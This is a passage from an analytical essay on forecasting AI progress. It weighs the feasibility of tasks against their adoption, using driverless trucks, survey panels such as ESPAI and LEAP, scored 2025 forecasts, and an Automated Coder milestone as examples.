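Much of the work of adopting a technology is ordinary skilled labour, such as connecting software to a firm's records, rewriting its procedures and training its staff. OpenAI employs engineers who do this for customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. HLMI would be able to do these engineers' tasks too, so the lag after it might be much shorter than the lag after electricity, when people had to redesign the factories themselves. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change.

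Things other than labour also cause delay. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious harm from failing to modernise. Better engineers would not solve that problem. A drug trial also has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse, and a legislature may take years to change a law even if AI drafts the bill in a minute. AI would probably shorten the lag most in lightly regulated work with little physical equipment, such as marketing, and least in work like air traffic control, so a single estimate of the lag for the whole economy would hide this difference.

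In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position after eighteen more months of AI progress. They call advanced AI transformative, but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They call the opposing view, that superintelligence would remove such bottlenecks, "technological determinism" and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and gave it little space, but the research organisation that the three announced in November 2026 will gather evidence on its prospects, as well as on the pace of diffusion and the bottlenecks.

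### Whether capability needs deployment

The replies about internal use and shorter lags depend on a capability coming before its use. Narayanan doubts that the order is so simple. He writes in his slides that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing. On this view, adoption is one of the things that make a task feasible for AI. For example, developers will not get an AI that handles insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk until insurers have used worse versions and corrected their mistakes.

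Self-driving cars support his argument, but chess does not. Most work lies between the two. Developers can check a computer program by running it, so AI can practise programming without a customer. They can't check a hospital's new rota that way, because its faults appear only when nurses try to work to it. But a company might get far without customers by using simulated offices, hired experts and its own staff as the first users. One test would be to give a new model to an insurer whose data had played no part in its training. If the model matched the clerks within a week, capability and adoption would be separate stages for that job. They would not be separate if it needed a year of corrections there and another year at the next insurer.

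Narayanan and Kapoor also write in *AGI is not a milestone* that until AI has spread everywhere, we won't know whether it could even in theory automate real work, because no test can reproduce the complexity of a real workplace. This seems too strong. We could learn a lot about whether a system can do a surgeon's job from a trial in only ten hospitals. But that trial would still be a deployment, and someone would have to permit it.

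If Narayanan is right about learning by doing, ESPAI's instruction to ignore adoption is harder for researchers to follow than it sounds. They could leave out the eventual widespread use of driverless trucks, but they would still have to forecast the earlier, limited use from which the trucks learn to drive. A state ban on driverless trucks would then delay both when they become feasible and when haulage firms buy them.

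## Checking feasibility and deployment forecasts against events

Checking whether a forecast came true requires a *resolution criterion*, an observable fact that decides the matter. Truck driving is a good test because ESPAI asks about it by name. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that truck drivers would be fully automatable by around the mid-2030s. In the 2016 round the date was 2027, so someone may soon want to score that forecast. The score will depend on whether they read it as a forecast of when AI could drive trucks or of when it would be deployed to drive them.

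| Question about trucks | Kind | Answer in late 2026 | Clear resolution criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a top lab build a driverless truck within a year? | Feasibility (ESPAI's standard for narrow tasks) | Yes for a motorway in good weather, unknown for all roads and weather | Only if the answer is yes |
| Can unaided machines do the job better and more cheaply than drivers? | Feasibility (ESPAI's standard for occupations) | Not on a strict reading | Not as worded |
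| Does any firm sell driverless haulage? | Adoption (first use) | Yes, on a few routes | Yes |
| Do driverless trucks cover half of all freight miles? | Adoption (wide use) | No | Yes, given a count of driverless miles |

*Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways* (Roberts, 2026) reports that today's automated trucks can drive on an interstate in good weather without human intervention, but their makers have yet to solve variable weather and road conditions. A truck that crossed Wyoming in a snowstorm would settle whether a top lab could solve those within a year if it chose to, but the absence of such a truck would not, because perhaps no lab has tried hard enough.

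ESPAI's question about truck drivers is harder to resolve. The industry is aiming for "Level 4" autonomy, which *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) describes as a truck that operates in limited zones with nobody in the cab and gets remote assistance when needed. A truck that needs remote assistance is not strictly unaided. It is also unclear how to tell whether the machine is cheaper. *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial-news site 中财网, states that Aurora, one of the leading firms, hopes to charge customers who own their trucks at least $0.85 a mile for its automated driver. But the company lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, so its prices reveal little about its costs. AI Impacts could make the question checkable by naming a set of routes and comparing crashes and total cost per mile, including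 the remote helpers' wages.

Checking whether a driverless service exists is much easier. Aurora has paying customers. Its rival Kodiak had not launched driverless long-haul service by September, when Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported that the company planned to start it by the end of the year. The question should still specify whether a truck with an observer on board counts.

Wide use is a long way off. Paxton (2026) reports in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. Four or five long-haul drivers cover about that distance in a year, at roughly 100,000 miles each. The haulage firm Hirschbach has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-powered trucks, but in October Aurora expected to miss its production target for the year.

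We could also ask about jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, AI experts were much more likely than the public to predict that AI would reduce the number of truck-driving jobs. Governments count such jobs, but the count alone doesn't show how much of any change is due to AI. Fong reports that a crackdown on licences for foreign drivers has left American trucking short of labour. Driverless trucks could therefore fill vacancies for years before they put any drivers out of work.

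In 2021, researchers could have checked Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists by giving deep-learning systems and radiologists the same scans. His advice to stop training radiologists takes far longer to judge, because a 30-year-old who ignored it in 2016 might work until the 2050s.

### Adding a lag to a feasibility date

A tempting way to turn ESPAI's dates into adoption dates is to estimate the adoption lag separately and add it on. In any one possible future this is correct:

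date of use = date of feasibility + adoption lag

But it generally fails for medians. Suppose that there are three equally likely futures for some job.

| Future | Feasible | Lag | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breakthrough, slow adoption | 2030 | 40 years | 2070 |
| Middling breakthrough, fast adoption | 2047 | 5 years | 2052 |
| Late breakthrough, fairly slow adoption | 2080 | 30 years | 2110 |

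The median feasibility date is 2047 and the median lag is 30 years, which add up to 2077, but the median date of use is 2070. Pairing the same three lags with the same three feasibility dates differently can put the median date of use anywhere from 2060 to 2087. So even if we knew the median feasibility date and median lag exactly, we would still be unsure of the median date of use by decades.

The difference between two mean dates is the mean lag, though the same isn't generally true of medians. But a mean date is of little use when some respondents answer "never", as some do in ESPAI. A better solution is to ask the same people for both dates, or to ask, "If this became feasible in 2035, when would half of firms use it?" Even if every FAOL respondent had been forecasting adoption, the 69 years between the HLMI and FAOL medians would not necessarily be the median lag respondents expected.

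The lag can also be negative, because firms often start using machines that are worse than people. Driverless trucks already carry freight on a few routes, though they don't yet meet ESPAI's standard for replacing truck drivers. If they meet it in 2035 and cover half of freight miles in 2050, the lag will be about minus nine years for first paid use and 15 years for half of freight miles. A lag therefore means little unless we say how much use it refers to.

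### Surveys that ask about use

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes many questions about adoption. Since June 2025 it has surveyed over 300 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 "superforecasters", who did very well in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to run monthly rounds until 2028. Most of the questions concern a quantity that somebody already measures, so the forecasts can be checked against later measurements.

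| Adoption question | Starting level | Experts' median for 2030 | Public's median for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (November 2024) | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US rideshare trips in autonomous vehicles | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 12% |

The experts also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the existing trend continued. They disagreed more about later dates. A quarter of them thought AI-discovered drugs would make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, and another quarter thought the share would be 10% or less.

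One argument for asking AI researchers only about feasibility is that they lack expertise in adoption. LEAP's first results support this argument less than one might expect, because computer scientists gave much the same answers as economists. Of the Institute's 408 comparisons between groups of experts, only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But the groups may all be equally bad at forecasting adoption, so the argument could still prove correct once the forecasts can be checked against events.

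LEAP also described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. No official statistic can show which scenario has come true, so the Institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

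Readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report in November 2025. The panel can resolve the scenario question by voting, but the vote will measure the panel's opinion in 2030.

Another survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), asked the same people about both AI's capability and its consequences. The respondents were American adults and staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work, but only 5% of American workers thought this about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link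 was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, which the survey could not have shown if it had put each question to a separate sample.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

We can already score some forecasts of both kinds. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast that year's developments, and the research group Epoch AI helped analyse the results. The forecasters were not typical of AI researchers. Most came through the Digest's newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

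The last column below compares the rise that the median forecast implied with the rise that occurred.

| Measure | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise ÷ actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
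| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

The forecasters did best on mathematics and machine-learning research, and worst on revenue. But they also missed over 40% of the rise on Cybench, which weakens the contrast between benchmarks and revenue. Unlike revenue, most benchmark scores can't go above 100%, which limits how far a forecast can fall short.

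The survey's starting figure for revenue was also out of date. According to Epoch AI, the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have taken it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold.

Revenue reflects how much people pay to use AI, so it is a closer measure of adoption than a benchmark score is. These unusually bullish forecasters still underestimated revenue. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

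For some of the questions on risk, forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of those areas, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could resolve that question. It is safer to use resolution criteria that can't be removed by the organisation that controls them.

### A mathematics problem, 24 years early

In the 2023 ESPAI round, the aggregate forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the date in the 2024 round was about 2054, and that in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

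The solution came about 24 years before the 50% date, but that alone doesn't prove the forecast bad. If forecasts are well calibrated, half of all events should come before their 50% dates. We need to know how likely researchers thought a solution was within three years. If the chance were the same every year and reached 50% after 27 years, the chance within three years would be

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

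ESPAI's averaged curve may well have given a higher figure, because some respondents expected a solution much sooner than others. Such forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened. A forecast of 7% scores (1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But a fair assessment of ESPAI should score all 39 narrow tasks. The tasks that AI has visibly done are the easiest to score, and counting only those would make researchers look too cautious.

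ESPAI's task is to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", so a proof counts only if people did no more than supply the list. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem by 2040. A joint proof by AI and mathematicians would meet LEAP's standard but not ESPAI's. However, ESPAI counts a task as feasible when a top lab could do it within a year, so if the Navier–Stokes solution qualifies, the task may have become feasible as early as autumn 2025.

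Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and found that most were too slow. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Measures of use also rose faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

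But Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. His review covers only 18 months and mostly subjects with published figures. Over a longer period, researchers have also made predictions that were too early. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of the 18 narrow tasks in the 2016 ESPAI round had later forecast dates by 2023, as did truck driving.

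HLMI requires AI to master every task, so the success in mathematics doesn't necessarily change when we should expect HLMI. If only three tasks remained, and we expected AI to master mathematics in 2050, nursing in 2060 and plumbing in 2070, we would expect HLMI in 2070. Mastering mathematics in 2026 instead would change that date only if it were evidence about when AI will master nursing and plumbing.

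An AI that can do original mathematics may speed up AI research, including research on robots. In 2023, the aggregate forecast put this mathematics problem three years after HLMI, so AI's success on it also shows that researchers can badly misjudge which work is hard for machines. But mathematicians can check a proof without physical trials, so progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in jobs such as medicine and plumbing.

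### A milestone inside one company

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a milestone that lies between feasibility and adoption. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI can meet this definition without the company firing anyone.

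This is a more practical test than a benchmark, because the AI must be able to do the company's real work, with its old code and vague instructions. But the AI doesn't have to be adopted beyond that one firm. If the company moves as fast as is technically feasible, the median dates as of August 2026 were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's range was very wide, from a 10% chance by June 2027 to a 90% chance by October 2070.

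One of their methods extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026 and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. He assumed that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles every five months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. METR estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who valued AI highly were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would make the date almost a year later.

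No company is likely to carry out the choice in the definition, so there is no direct way to tell when the milestone has been reached. Managers could say whether they would give up their AI tools or their engineers, but an AI company might have commercial reasons to exaggerate. A company could instead compare how much working code it produces when its AI tools are down with how much it produces when most of its engineers are on holiday. The test would need to run for months, because a few days would miss slower effects, such as mistakes that only an experienced engineer would have caught.
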